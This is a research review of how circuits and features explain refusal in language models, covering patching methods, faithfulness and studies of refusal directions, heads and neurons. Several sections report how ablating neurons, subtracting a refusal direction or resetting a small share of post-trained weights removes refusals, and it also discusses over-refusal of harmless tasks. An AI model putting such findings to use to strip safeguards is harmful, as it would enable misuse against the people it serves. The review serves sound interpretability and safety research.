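# Circuits versus Features in Explaining Refusal and Other Safety-Relevant Behaviour of Language Models

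## What circuits and features are, and why refusal is a test case

A language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Developers first pretrain the network to predict the next token across a very large body of text, which produces a base model. They then post-train the base model on example dialogues and feedback, which turns it into a chat model that follows instructions but declines harmful ones, a behaviour researchers call refusal. For example, a chat model asked to write a phishing email will usually apologise and explain why it won't.

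Language models learn to refuse during training, which adjusts billions of numerical weights without specifying what they compute. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work this out. To explain refusal, its researchers have looked for circuits and features. A circuit is the set of model parts that cause the refusal, together with the connections between them. A feature is something the model represents in the process of refusing, such as "this request is harmful".

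### Components and the residual stream

Almost all of this work concerns transformers, the standard design for language models, and it leans on a description in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021). The model first converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers that may run to hundreds in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. That vector is the starting state of the residual stream at the token's position. The stream then passes through a series of layers, each with an attention block and an MLP block (short for multi-layer perceptron). Leaving out some technical detail, one layer does this to the vector x at position i:

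x̃ᵢ = xᵢ + Attn(x₁, …, xᵢ)

xᵢ (next layer) = x̃ᵢ + MLP(x̃ᵢ)

Each block computes an update from the current vector and adds it to that vector. After the last layer, a matrix converts the vector into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and the model turns these logits into probabilities for the next token.

The attention block can use information from earlier positions, while the MLP block uses only the current one. Attention consists of several heads running in parallel. Each head reads information from the stream at one token and writes it into the stream at another. An MLP block consists of neurons, each of which responds to some pattern in the vector. Heads, MLP blocks and neurons are the model's components.

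Since components only add to the stream, its value at any point is the sum of the original token vector and everything earlier components added. A researcher can therefore delete or replace one term of the sum and see how the output changes. Distant layers can also interact directly, because what one layer adds stays in the stream until a later component cancels it.

The individual numbers in the stream have no special status. Rotating the whole space, with a matching rotation of every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged, so there is little point in asking what the 500th number means. If the stream carries anything a person could recognise, a direction in the space is a more natural place to look for it.

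### Features and superposition

The idea that concepts correspond to directions is older than transformers. In models that assign vectors to words, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a vector near "queen", which suggests that gender has a direction. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) states the general hypothesis that a network represents features 1 and 2, present with strengths x₁ and x₂, as x₁W₁ + x₂W₂, where W₁ and W₂ are the features' directions. A later component can pick out one feature in a single step, by taking the dot product of this vector with that feature's direction.

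The definition of a feature is less settled than the notation suggests. The same paper considers three definitions: any function of the input, any property a human would understand, and any property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron. It adopts the third, though it acknowledges that this definition is slightly circular. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four things researchers now call features: single neurons, directions, entries in a learned dictionary, and nodes in a circuit. In work on refusal, the word mostly means a property that a direction represents.

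A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to each other, but for vastly more that are nearly at right angles. Superposition is the hypothesis that networks use these nearly perpendicular directions to represent more features than they have dimensions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues demonstrated this by training a tiny network to store five features, of unequal importance, in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network gave each of the two most important ones its own axis and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them as two opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

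Suppose five features are represented in two dimensions by unit vectors 72 degrees apart, pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon. If one feature is present with strength 1, the dot product is 1 for that feature, 0.31 for its two neighbours and −0.81 for the other two, although all four should be zero. The network can remove these errors by subtracting a small constant and setting negative values to zero. If two features that are not neighbours are present together, however, the dot product is only 0.19 for each of them and 0.62 for the absent feature between them, so this correction fails. Superposition is therefore useful when features are rare enough that they seldom occur together. Real models have far more dimensions and so much milder interference, but the same tradeoff between the number of features and interference applies.

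Superposition would also explain why single neurons are so often hard to interpret, since no single label will fit a neuron that several features share. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in a vision network that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs.

### Circuits, and the choice of unit

*Zoom In* also gave the field its first definition of a circuit, which it described as a set of features and the weighted connections between them. It traced a car detector in that vision network back to detectors for wheels and windows. Later work on language models mostly used components, such as attention heads and MLP blocks, as the nodes instead, because researchers can list these directly from the architecture but have to find features first.

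*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) is the standard example of a successful circuit explanation. It describes a circuit in GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. The team worked backwards from the output, replacing one head's contribution at a time with its value on a sentence with three unrelated names, and identified 26 heads in seven classes. These heads carry out a procedure a person could follow. Some detect that "John" has occurred twice, others steer attention away from "John", and the name movers copy the remaining name. When the team held every head outside the circuit at an average value, the circuit kept 87% of the model's preference for "Mary" over "John". Even this explanation had gaps.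 Knocking out all the name movers reduced performance by only 5%, because backup heads copied the name instead, and the team did not study the MLP blocks.

Later measurements suggest that component circuits are less informative than this example implies. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits for six tasks, including this one, in five models. Their results depended heavily on which units they used as nodes. With heads and MLP blocks, largely the same components recurred across examples of a task, but removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task only slightly more, on average, than removing another task's circuit. The difference was 0.7 percentage points with one of their two extraction methods and 5.4 with the other. With single neurons, the circuits were specific to their tasks, but the neurons that recurred across examples made up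 only about 4% of a typical example's circuit.

That choice involves two separate questions: where the model computes a behaviour and what it represents along the way. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024), a survey, opens with a case that shows the difference. A model may refuse a request because it represents the request as toxic, or because the request mentions a demographic group that often appears in toxic text. A list of the attention heads responsible would not, by itself, show which reason applied. The difference matters because a refusal based on toxicity is much more likely to generalise correctly to new requests.

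A direction that separates toxic from innocent requests has the opposite weakness, since it doesn't show which components compute the distinction or whether anything later in the model uses it. Networks do represent some things they don't use. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite language models that encode linguistic properties irrelevant to their training task. They also distinguish showing that a component matters from showing what it does. When a researcher removes an attention head, other components may partly compensate, so the measured effect combines the head's own contribution with changes in later components.

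Circuits and features are compatible. The original circuits consisted of features, and researchers have since returned to building them that way in language models. A circuit of heads can involve features too. *Talking Heads*, a study of two language models, found that components write features into small subspaces of the residual stream, which later layers read. Components and features are parts of the same computation, and a researcher has to choose a unit and a place to start. An advantage of components is that a researcher can test them all. Directions can point anywhere, so finding them takes an extra tool, such as a classifier or a second trained network, but they are more likely to match a concept a person would recognise. Hu and colleagues recommend treating the unit itself as a hypothesis that the evidence may overturn, which seems right given how different the same tasks looked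 to Li and Subramani at two levels of detail.

### Refusal as an object of study

Refusal matters for safety because it is one of the main barriers that keep people from using a capable model to do harm, and it matters more as models gain the ability to act in the world. Users of openly released models can also inspect and alter the weights, which makes it useful to know how refusal works and how easily they can remove it.

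Refusal is also unusual in that developers train it in largely after pretraining, often by pairing harmful prompts with polite refusals, so researchers can compare a model before and after. The comparison is imperfect because base models already refuse some harmful requests. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Base LLMs refuse too*, gave 100 harmful requests to three base models and found that they refused 48% on average, against 90% for the chat versions. Two of the three may have learned to refuse from ChatGPT transcripts in their pretraining data. The third, LLaMA 1 7B, was trained on web text that predates ChatGPT, and it still refused about half, in blunter words than its chat version.

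How much post-training adds to a base model's tendency to refuse seems to depend on the model. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) compared the direction associated with refusal in the base and finished chat versions of OLMo-3, an open model whose developer publishes checkpoints from the whole of training. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.155, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. A matched chance comparison seldom exceeded 0.07, so the base model's direction is a real but weak forerunner of the chat model's. In Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Kissane and colleagues could change the base model's refusals by transferring the chat model's direction into it. But *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) reports that the base model's direction generally fails to steer the tuned model, in those two models among others. Post-training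 most likely builds on an existing tendency to refuse and changes its form considerably.

Refusal is also convenient to study experimentally. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. Without any intervention, these models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests from a public benchmark. Not every chat model refuses this often, and one version of Mistral 7B complied about 70% of the time on the harmful benchmark in *Refuse without Refusal* (2026). Refusals are easy to score because they tend to contain stock phrases, such as "I'm sorry", that a program can search for. A phrase search does not show whether an answer without an apology is harmful, or even coherent, so Arditi, Obeso and colleagues also used a separate model to classify answers as safe or unsafe.

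Refusal also lends itself to comparison, because changing a word or two in a prompt can change whether a model refuses. For example, a model may explain how to open the lock on one's own front door but refuse when the door is a neighbour's. Any difference in how the model processes the two prompts internally is a candidate cause of the refusal. Researchers often compare whole sets of harmful and harmless instructions instead, as Arditi and colleagues did, but those sets can also differ in topic and style.

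In other respects refusal is a poor match for the methods that worked on GPT-2. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses indirect-object identification partly because the task has one correct next token and partly because its templates let an experimenter vary names, places and objects one at a time. A refusal has no single correct token. It can open with an apology, a warning or a statement about being an AI, and it may run for several paragraphs, so an experimenter who wants a single measure must choose a proxy for the whole answer. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) distinguishes 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of requests that break a content policy, exceed the model's abilities or are too vague to answer, and finds a distinct direction for each. A circuit traced on one kind of prompt therefore might not explain the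 other kinds of refusal.

These difficulties underlie the dispute over circuits and features. Arditi and colleagues first looked for a refusal circuit, as they explained in *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, an April 2024 blog post previewing their paper. Standard methods for testing components gave them "the rough outlines of a circuit" but little insight. They then turned to features and found a single direction that could switch refusal off when removed and on when added. In a footnote, they guessed that fine-tuning may nudge existing circuitry rather than create new circuits, which would leave a circuit search with little to find. They did not claim to know how the model computes the direction from a request or how the direction leads to the words of a refusal. To study the first question, they proposed returning to circuits, with features as the nodes. Researchers still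 disagree about whether the first attempt failed because refusal has no informative circuit or because heads and neurons were the wrong components to build one from.

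## Testing which components cause a refusal

To find a refusal circuit, researchers compare a run of the model that ends in a refusal with a similar run that doesn't. They build matched harmful and harmless prompts, choose a numerical measure of refusal, and save the model's activations on both kinds of prompt. They then copy activations from one run into the other and rank the components by how much the measure changes. Finally, they check whether the top-ranked components can reproduce the refusal together.

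### Matched prompts and a refusal score

Patching only detects components that respond to a difference between the two prompts, so the choice of prompts limits what the search can find. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate this with a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Comparing that prompt with "The Louvre is in" finds components that process the landmark, while comparing it with an Italian translation finds components that track the language. Neither comparison will find a component that registers that the sentence is about a location, because all three prompts are. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend using small differences to explore and a wide range of prompts to confirm a circuit.

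*Refusal mechanisms*, a December 2023 blog post by two of the researchers who later found the refusal direction, kept the difference between harmful and harmless prompts very small. It studied Llama-2-7b-chat, Meta's 7-billion-parameter chat model. Every prompt followed the template "Tell me how to make a …", filled in with one of 16 harmful objects, such as a gun, or one of 16 harmless ones, such as a pie. Some objects take more tokens than others, so the authors padded the prompts so that each object's last token fell at the same position.

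Their refusal score was the logit of "Sorry" minus the logit of "Sure" just before the model begins its answer. If "Sorry" has a logit of 12 and "Sure" a logit of 7, the score is 5 and the model is leaning towards refusal. The score cleanly separated the harmful prompts from the harmless ones. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends logit differences in general, partly because they can reveal components that work against the behaviour.

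Liu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Perturbation Probing*, compared the average logit of several refusing opening tokens with that of several complying ones. The sign of the difference matched whether the model went on to refuse or comply for 94–100% of harmful prompts in three model families. The choice of tokens still matters, though. When they switched to an entirely different refusal token, their search for important neurons returned a list that overlapped with the original by only 30%. Some models also reason before answering, so their first words belong to the reasoning. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) had to strip out that reasoning before it could sort answers into refusals and compliance. A refusal score therefore measures which way the model leans as it starts to answer, not how harmful the full answer would be.

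### Activation patching

Activation patching takes three runs. The researcher runs the model on the harmful prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the harmless prompt and records the refusal score. The third run repeats the harmless prompt but replaces one activation, such as the output of one attention head, with its saved value from the harmful run, and the model recomputes everything that depends on that activation. If the refusal score rises, the copied activation carries something that pushes the model towards refusing. Researchers often rescale the result, as *Beyond Shallow Alignment* does for whole layers, so that 0 means the patch had no effect and 1 means it moved the score all the way to that of the run the activation came from.

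Copying a component's activations from the harmful run into the harmless one tests whether the component is sufficient for refusal, and copying in the other direction tests whether it is necessary. The two tests can give very different results, as Heimersheim and Nanda stress, so a researcher who patches in only one direction can miss part of a circuit. Suppose either of two heads can trigger a refusal alone. Copying one of them into the harmless run will produce a refusal, but replacing one of them in the harmful run will change nothing, because the other still works. If refusal needs both heads, copying one into the harmless run will do nothing, but replacing either one in the harmful run will prevent the refusal.

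Backup heads, like those in GPT-2's circuit for indirect objects, resemble the case where either head is enough, but they usually compensate only partly for the loss of the original head. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement of about 70% compensation, which leaves about 30% of the original head's effect visible.

A positive result is also harder to interpret when the component is in a late layer. Its saved activation already includes the results of earlier processing of the harmful prompt, so copying it can produce a refusal even if the steps that matter happened much earlier. Partly for this reason, researchers usually begin with the whole residual stream, testing each layer and token position to see where the relevant information is. They then test attention and MLP outputs at those places, followed by single heads or neurons. Finally, they use path patching, which lets a copied activation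 affect only one chosen later component, to test whether the two components are directly connected.

### Six heads in Llama 2

*Refusal mechanisms* followed this order. Patching the residual stream had strong effects in two places, as expected. Patching early layers at the object's position in effect replaced "pie" with a harmful object. Patching late layers at the last token replaced the output the model had almost finished computing.

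Patching also had an unexpected effect in a third place, at a formatting token in layers 5 to 15. This token, the opening bracket of the marker that ends the user's turn, has nothing to do with the object. Patching the stream there at layer 9 made the model refuse to explain how to make a pie and warn that making one without proper training could be dangerous. The model still identified the request as being about a pie. The authors concluded that it represents what the task is separately from whether it is harmful.

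They then traced most of this signal to attention heads in layers 5 to 10, and six heads passed their threshold. Copying the outputs of these six heads at that one token produced only a partial refusal. The model said it was happy to help with the pie but couldn't provide a recipe containing harmful or illegal ingredients. When they doubled the heads' contribution, the model refused outright, and it also refused requests about fishing rods, quilts, teddy bears and poems. Doubling is weaker evidence than ordinary patching because it can push the residual stream to values that these heads would not produce on a real harmful request.

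The authors reported the reverse experiment when a reader asked about it in the comments. They had run harmful prompts while replacing the six heads' outputs with those from a harmless prompt, and had also tried ablating the heads. The model still refused strongly in both cases. They concluded that other pathways could trigger refusal, so the six heads were sufficient but not necessary.

One more experiment favoured an explanation in terms of features, because it suggested that the signal the six heads write matters more to refusal than the heads themselves. For each head, the researchers subtracted its average output on harmless prompts from its average output on harmful ones. The resulting directions were similar, so the researchers averaged them into one. Adding this direction to the stream at the formatting token made the model refuse a request for a smoothie recipe. Subtracting it could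 suppress refusal of a harmful request, which removing the heads had failed to do.

These results come from 32 short prompts, one model and refusals triggered by dangerous objects. In preliminary tests with other templates, four heads recurred across all of them, so the result isn't purely an effect of the wording.

### Attribution patching and EAP-IG

The researchers hoped that edge attribution patching, a faster method, would reveal a more detailed circuit. Exact patching needs a separate run for each component or connection it tests, and even GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024, *Have Faith in Faithfulness*).

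Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from a gradient, which measures how quickly the refusal score S would change if an activation changed slightly. If a component's activation is a in the original run and a′ in the contrasting run, then

estimated effect of patching = (a′ − a) · ∂S/∂a

One backward pass gives the gradient for every component. Edge attribution patching (EAP) applies the same idea to a connection by multiplying the change in the earlier component's output by the gradient at the later component's input.

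The estimate assumes that the gradient stays constant from a to a′, which is often false. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found only a weak relationship between estimated and exact effects (R² = 0.27), and the estimates were about twice as large as they should have been. Estimates can also be far too small when a head already attends almost entirely to one token, because its attention weights then barely respond to small changes. *AtP* (2024) found that the method can miss components that matter for this reason.

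In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) traced most of the error to how the rest of the network responds to the patch. With δ = a′ − a, the largest missing term is usually ½ δᵀHδ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the score with respect to the activation. They divide the size of this term by the size of the original estimate to get a reliability score. A value far below 1 suggests that the estimate is sound, and a value near 1 means that even its sign may be wrong. Researchers can then correct only the doubtful estimates. In Llama-3.1-8B, correcting in several small steps reduced the error by up to 82%. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) found that four components accounted for 80% of the errors in a test on GPT-2, so the errors may also be concentrated in a few components.

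EAP-IG, which Hanna and colleagues introduced, deals with the changing gradient by averaging it over several points between the two prompts. The IG stands for integrated gradients, an older method for measuring how much each part of an input matters. The score of the connection from component u to component v is

score(u, v) = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · (1/m) Σₖ₌₁ᵐ ∂L(e′ + (k/m)(e − e′)) / ∂zᵥ

The symbols mean the following:

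- zᵤ is the output of u on the clean prompt, which shows the behaviour (here, the harmful prompt), and z′ᵤ is its output on the corrupted prompt (here, the harmless one).
- e and e′ are the token vectors with which the model starts on the clean and corrupted prompts.
- m is the number of steps, and k counts them from 1 to m. Hanna and colleagues used m = 5.
- L is a loss, here the refusal score with its sign reversed.
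- ∂L/∂zᵥ is the gradient of that loss with respect to the input of v.

A positive score means that switching the connection to its harmless value should weaken refusal.

An invented example shows why averaging helps. Suppose the refusal score rises by 1 for each unit of some activation up to 2, then stays flat. The activation is 3 on the harmful prompt and 0 on the harmless one, so patching in the harmless value would lower the score by 2. Plain attribution patching takes the gradient at 3, where the curve is flat, so it estimates no effect. If the activation moves evenly between the prompts, EAP-IG with five steps takes gradients at 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3. Three are 1 and two are 0, so the average is 0.6 and the estimated drop is 0.6 × 3 = 1.8.

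Hanna and colleagues compared the methods on six simple tasks in GPT-2 small, and EAP-IG produced circuits at least as good as EAP's on all of them. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) later found EAP-IG ahead in seven of eight comparisons on other models. But EAP-IG's individual estimates were not consistently closer to the exact effects, and its advantage seems to come from ranking the few most important connections better. On the indirect-object task, exact patching gave clearly better circuits than either approximation. The approximate scores are best used to shortlist connections, which the researcher still has to test by exact patching.

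### Faithfulness

To build a circuit from the scores, a researcher adds high-scoring connections until the circuit can do the task by itself. The usual test is to run the model on the harmful prompt while every connection outside the circuit carries its value from the harmless prompt. The result is

faithfulness = (circuit-only score − corrupted score) / (clean score − corrupted score)

Suppose the refusal score is 5 on the harmful prompt and −4 on the harmless one, and the circuit alone gives 3.6. Faithfulness is (3.6 + 4) / (5 + 4) = 0.84. This is just under 0.85, the threshold Hanna and colleagues used, which has since become common. They wanted circuits that reached it with only 1–2% of the model's connections.

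The threshold is a convention, and passing it doesn't make a circuit unique or complete. Hanna and colleagues point out that many circuits may be equally faithful. In one of their tasks, a variant of EAP-IG found a fully faithful circuit, while circuits built from exact patching scores were less faithful. They suspected that the variant scored well because it left out heads that work against the task. Faithfulness can exceed 1, because a circuit without such opposing parts may show the behaviour more strongly than the whole model. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) notes that faithfulness also depends on what the researcher substitutes for the rest of the model.

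Researchers can also test the connections outside the circuit on their own, and test random circuits. Both should have low faithfulness. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) ran both checks in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, on circuits that carry the effect of an already known refusal direction. The outside connections had almost no faithfulness, and random circuits twice the size stayed below 0.1.

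By April 2024, when they published *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, Arditi and colleagues had used activation, path and attribution patching to find the rough outlines of a refusal circuit, but had gained little insight into how it worked. In Llama 2, patching located a signal at one token and in six heads, which could not have been guessed from the model's answers. It did not show how those heads detect a harmful request, what the other pathways are or how later layers turn the signal into a refusal.

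### Searches at a finer grain

Two methods from 2026 looked for smaller units than heads. Perturbation probing, from Liu and colleagues, searches the neurons in the MLP blocks. It runs each harmful prompt twice, once as written and once with the key words altered so that the model recognises them less easily. Each neuron n then gets the score

Iₙ = cₙ × Δaₙ

where Δaₙ is the change in the neuron's activation between the two runs. The other factor, cₙ, measures how strongly the neuron's output pushes the final logits towards refusing words rather than complying ones, and it comes from the weights alone. A neuron scores highly only if it both reacts to the change and affects the opening words.

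In Qwen3-4B, a chat model from Alibaba, Liu and colleagues used the method to rank 350,208 neurons with 16 prompts. They kept the top 50, all in the last 7 of the model's 36 layers. Switching these off reduced the gap between refusing and complying logits by 64%, while switching off 50 random neurons in the same layers changed it by 0.2%. On 200 new harmful prompts, switching off the top 50 still reduced the gap by 57%. Copying their activations from harmful prompts into harmless ones produced refusals on all six prompts tested. This is a strong result by the standards of the Llama 2 study, because intervening on the same neurons worked in both directions.

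Without the 50 neurons, the model changed the form of its response on 80% of 520 harmful requests, but Liu and colleagues counted only three responses as compliance, all with disclaimers. Most often, the model replaced a stock refusal with a warning that the act was illegal or unethical. They concluded that the neurons control which kind of refusal the model gives and have little influence on whether it helps. Another test in the same paper seems to conflict with this. On the prompts used to find the neurons, they counted 12 of 14 refusals as turning into compliance, judging by the first 60 tokens. A short extract may not distinguish compliance from a warning that engages with the request, so the larger test is probably more reliable. Either way, a large fall in the refusal score is poor evidence that a model has become willing to help.

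The neurons were also specific to the kind of request. Prompts about suicide gave a list that shared 66% of its neurons with the general one. Switching off the neurons on the general list changed 7 of 17 responses to those prompts from unclear to refusal. Switching off 50 neurons reduced the gap by 39% in Llama-3.2-3B but had no effect in Gemma-2-9B. The method ranks only MLP neurons, so a null result may mean that attention carries more of the signal in that model, or that later processing cancels what the neurons contribute.

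In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) learn a ranking of the model's parts directly instead of estimating each part's effect. At every training step, the method picks a random number k, keeps roughly the k highest-ranked parts and sets the rest to their values from a contrasting run. It then adjusts the ranking so that the kept parts preserve the behaviour better. Because k varies, the ranking gives a series of nested circuits, with the most important parts in the smallest one.

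The method leads a public benchmark for finding circuits, with an average score of 5.6 against 1.95 for the next-best method. The benchmark averages faithfulness across circuit sizes, and circuits that exactly matched the full model would score about 1. Much of the lead therefore comes from circuits that exaggerate the behaviour. Arora and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and propose another measure, based on how often a small circuit still ranks the right answer above the alternative. On that measure, their method scores much closer to integrated gradients.

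To find which post-training changes are responsible for refusal, the method was applied to weights, comparing a chat model with the base model it came from. In Llama-3.1-8B, returning the top-ranked 1% of weights to their base values removed nearly all refusals. On a benchmark not used for the ranking, the share of harmful requests the model answered rose from 27% to 99%. Its score on school maths problems barely changed, from 81% to 79.5%, and its instruction-following score fell from 75% to 72%. In a 1B model, resetting 2% of the weights had a similar effect. This is good evidence that refusal depends on a small part of what post-training changed, and that this part is largely separate from general ability.

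This result is weaker evidence of a compact mechanism. One percent of an 8B model is about 80 million weights, and a simpler gradient-based ranking also removed most refusals with 1%, though it damaged instruction following much more. More than one set of weights can therefore be used to remove most refusals. The location of the selected weights also depended on the model. In the 1B model, Arora and colleagues found little localisation, except that early layers were slightly under-represented. In the 8B model, the second quarter of the layers was heavily over-represented, as were the attention weights that determine what information a head copies.

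That part of the 8B model roughly matches the layers where the signal appeared in Llama 2, which has the same number of layers. The neurons that shaped the wording of Qwen's refusals were in much later layers. Attention in the first half of a model may help determine whether it refuses, and late MLP neurons may help choose the words. No study has tested this in one model, and comparing results from three models and three methods gives only suggestive evidence.

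## When component attribution explains little, and how that shows

Arditi and colleagues tested components with the standard tools but could not explain how refusal works. Later studies suggest several reasons why such a search can fail. Several heads may do the same job, so that removing one changes nothing. The highest-scoring components may be ones the model needs for every task. A scoring method may also rank the heads that write the refusal above the head that triggers it. Arditi and colleagues instead suspected that fine-tuning never builds a refusal circuit. These causes affect the measurements differently, so a researcher can often tell which one applies.

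### Heads that do the same job

Suppose a model refuses whenever its residual stream holds at least 2 units of some signal, and two heads each write 3 units on a harmful prompt. If a researcher removes either head alone, 3 units remain and the model still refuses, so each head looks irrelevant. Removing both leaves no signal, and the model complies.

How much of this the researcher sees depends on the measure. Removing one head halves the signal, so measuring the signal directly would reveal both heads, but counting refusals would reveal neither. A logit-based refusal score is somewhere in between, depending on how much it levels off once the signal passes 2. Backup heads are harder to detect, because even the signal stays constant if the second head writes nothing until the first is removed and then writes 3 units.

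Testing heads in pairs would be enough in this example, but Qwen3-8B, a chat model with 1,152 heads, has 662,976 pairs, and more than two heads may perform the same function. Researchers therefore tend to rank heads, then remove them in groups. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) did this for heads that suppress refusal in reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. Removing 10% of the heads it had identified more than doubled the refusal score. The paper still lists self-repair, in which other components compensate for those removed, as a limitation of ablation.

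Replacing a single attention head's output can have little effect on refusal. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) studied over-refusal, in which a model declines a harmless task, such as classifying the sentiment of a sentence about killing, because the text resembles a harmful request. They paired prompts that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused with prompts it answered, copied one head's output at the last token from the answered prompt into the refused one, and checked whether the model now answered. The three strongest heads, in layers 29 and 30, each flipped 3 of 49 over-refusals. None of the 15 heads they tested flipped any of 10 refusals of harmful requests. But steering the whole residual stream at layer 30 cut over-refusal from 55% to about 18%, so intervening at that layer could change the decision even though patching its heads one at a time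 rarely did.

Maskey and colleagues conclude that many late heads and layers jointly commit the model to refusing, though they treat the patching results as only indicative. Ten prompts are too few to rule out a modest effect, since a head that flipped a quarter of such refusals would have about a 6% chance of flipping none of the ten. They also patched only the last token, whereas the six heads in Llama 2 acted at an earlier formatting token. The result is good evidence that no single late head determines whether the model refuses, but it doesn't show that the heads duplicate one another, since MLP blocks or earlier positions could carry the signal.

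*Beyond Shallow Alignment* gives more direct evidence of duplication. It studies three base models trained to refuse by three methods: imitating example answers, imitating answers that begin with written reasoning, and learning from pairs of better and worse answers. In Gemma-2-9B, both methods without written reasoning produced components with similar effects, between 0.24 and 0.47 on a scale where 1 is the whole difference between the two runs. Five such components would add up to more than the whole difference, which suggests that their contributions overlap. Steering a single head in the version trained to imitate example answers barely reduced harmful answers, probably because the other heads compensated. Training with written reasoning gave the same base model an uneven circuit, in which MLP blocks had much larger effects than heads. Redundancy therefore seems to depend partly on how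 developers train refusal.

Searching for a circuit several times and comparing the results can also expose redundancy. *SafeEvo* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) did this with units inside the MLP blocks. Its method learns which units to switch on so that the selected units alone produce refusals and the remaining ones produce compliance, with a penalty to keep the selection small. In the base version of Llama-3-8B, the circuit contained 0.74% of the units. It refused every harmful request in a dataset the search had not used, while the rest of the model refused none.

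Repeated searches at the same checkpoint gave different circuits, with an average overlap of 0.26 (the number of units in both circuits divided by the number in at least one). Two circuits of equal size with this overlap would share about 41% of their units, while random selections of the same size would share less than 1%. The circuits seem to have a common core, plus units that other units can replace.

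Yu and colleagues take this as evidence that models implement refusal redundantly. But the intact base model refused only 48% of the requests, while its circuit refused all of them. A search that trains its selection on refusals may assemble a refusing network from parts that work differently in the full model. Their ablation test avoids this problem. Removing the circuit cut refusals on another benchmark to below 1% in all three base models, and it increased harmful answers much more than removing a random selection did. But if removing one circuit ends refusal, the other circuits can't fully substitute for it, so their common core is probably necessary.

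*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025) finds that safety depends on a small subset of heads, which *Beyond Shallow Alignment* puts at 50 in Llama models. This still fits the redundancy account, because 50 heads can be a small part of a model and contain plenty of duplication. The first paper also used the refusal direction to choose which heads to remove, which gave it more information than a blind search would have. It proposes switching heads off at random during training, which spreads safety over more of them and makes the model more robust to losing a few. This would also make single-head tests less informative.

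### Circuits that serve every task

A component can also pass a removal test because the model needs it for everything. Removing it would stop refusals, but it would damage arithmetic and grammar too.

Li and Subramani designed their study to detect this. Their six tasks were addition, Boolean logic, identifying indirect objects, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and an easier and a harder set of school science questions. In five models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters, they used 1,000 examples of each task to extract circuits and 200 others to test them. They scored nodes with EAP-IG and, separately, with relevance patching, which replaces the ordinary gradient with a modified backward pass. For each example they kept the top-scoring 10% of nodes, and a task's circuit consisted of the nodes kept for at least half of its examples.

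The first measure was reuse, the share of an example's circuit that belongs to the circuit for the whole task. With EAP-IG, median reuse was 88.6% for heads and MLP blocks and 3.9% for single neurons. By this measure, the component circuits look like stable descriptions of how a model does a task. For most tasks, removing them also did more damage than removing the same number of random components of the same type.

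To test whether a circuit belongs to its task, Li and Subramani calculated a specificity gap:

gap for task A = D(A, A) − average of D(A, B) over the other tasks B

Suppose removing the addition circuit lowers accuracy on addition by 60 points, and removing the other tasks' circuits lowers it by 59 points on average. The gap is 1 point, so the addition circuit explains almost nothing specific to addition. With EAP-IG, the average gap was 0.7 points for components and 29.4 for neurons.

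The component circuits for different tasks overlapped heavily, with an average overlap of 0.56 between two tasks under EAP-IG. When Li and Subramani applied their two attribution methods to the same task, the two circuits had an overlap of only 0.23. The choice of method therefore changed the circuit more than the choice of task did. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. One of the three shared heads attended mostly to the start of the text, whatever the task.

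Excluding the shared components from a circuit did not isolate the task's own mechanism either. For most tasks, removing only the components that distinguished its circuit from another task's hurt performance on the other tasks at least as much as on the task itself. Addition was the exception, since removing its distinctive components reduced accuracy by 95% on addition and 25% on the other tasks. In a preliminary test on Gemma-2-2B, circuits made of features from sparse autoencoders (networks trained to rewrite activations as sums of a few learned features) were about as specific as neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent.

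Li and Subramani's six tasks did not include refusal, and none required a long answer, so their results suggest a risk for refusal circuits but do not measure it. They note that the results apply less directly to safety interventions that change directions in activation space instead of removing whole components. They also suggest that components may be shared because models use general-purpose operations for many behaviours. Arora and colleagues removed most refusals from an 8B model with little loss in maths, which is evidence that refusal is fairly specific at the level of weights.

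A direct test of a refusal circuit would be to remove circuits extracted for unrelated tasks and see whether refusals fall just as much. Liu and colleagues compared against removing random neurons, which controls for the number of units removed. But random neurons are mostly unimportant for any task, so this comparison doesn't show whether the chosen units are specific to refusal.

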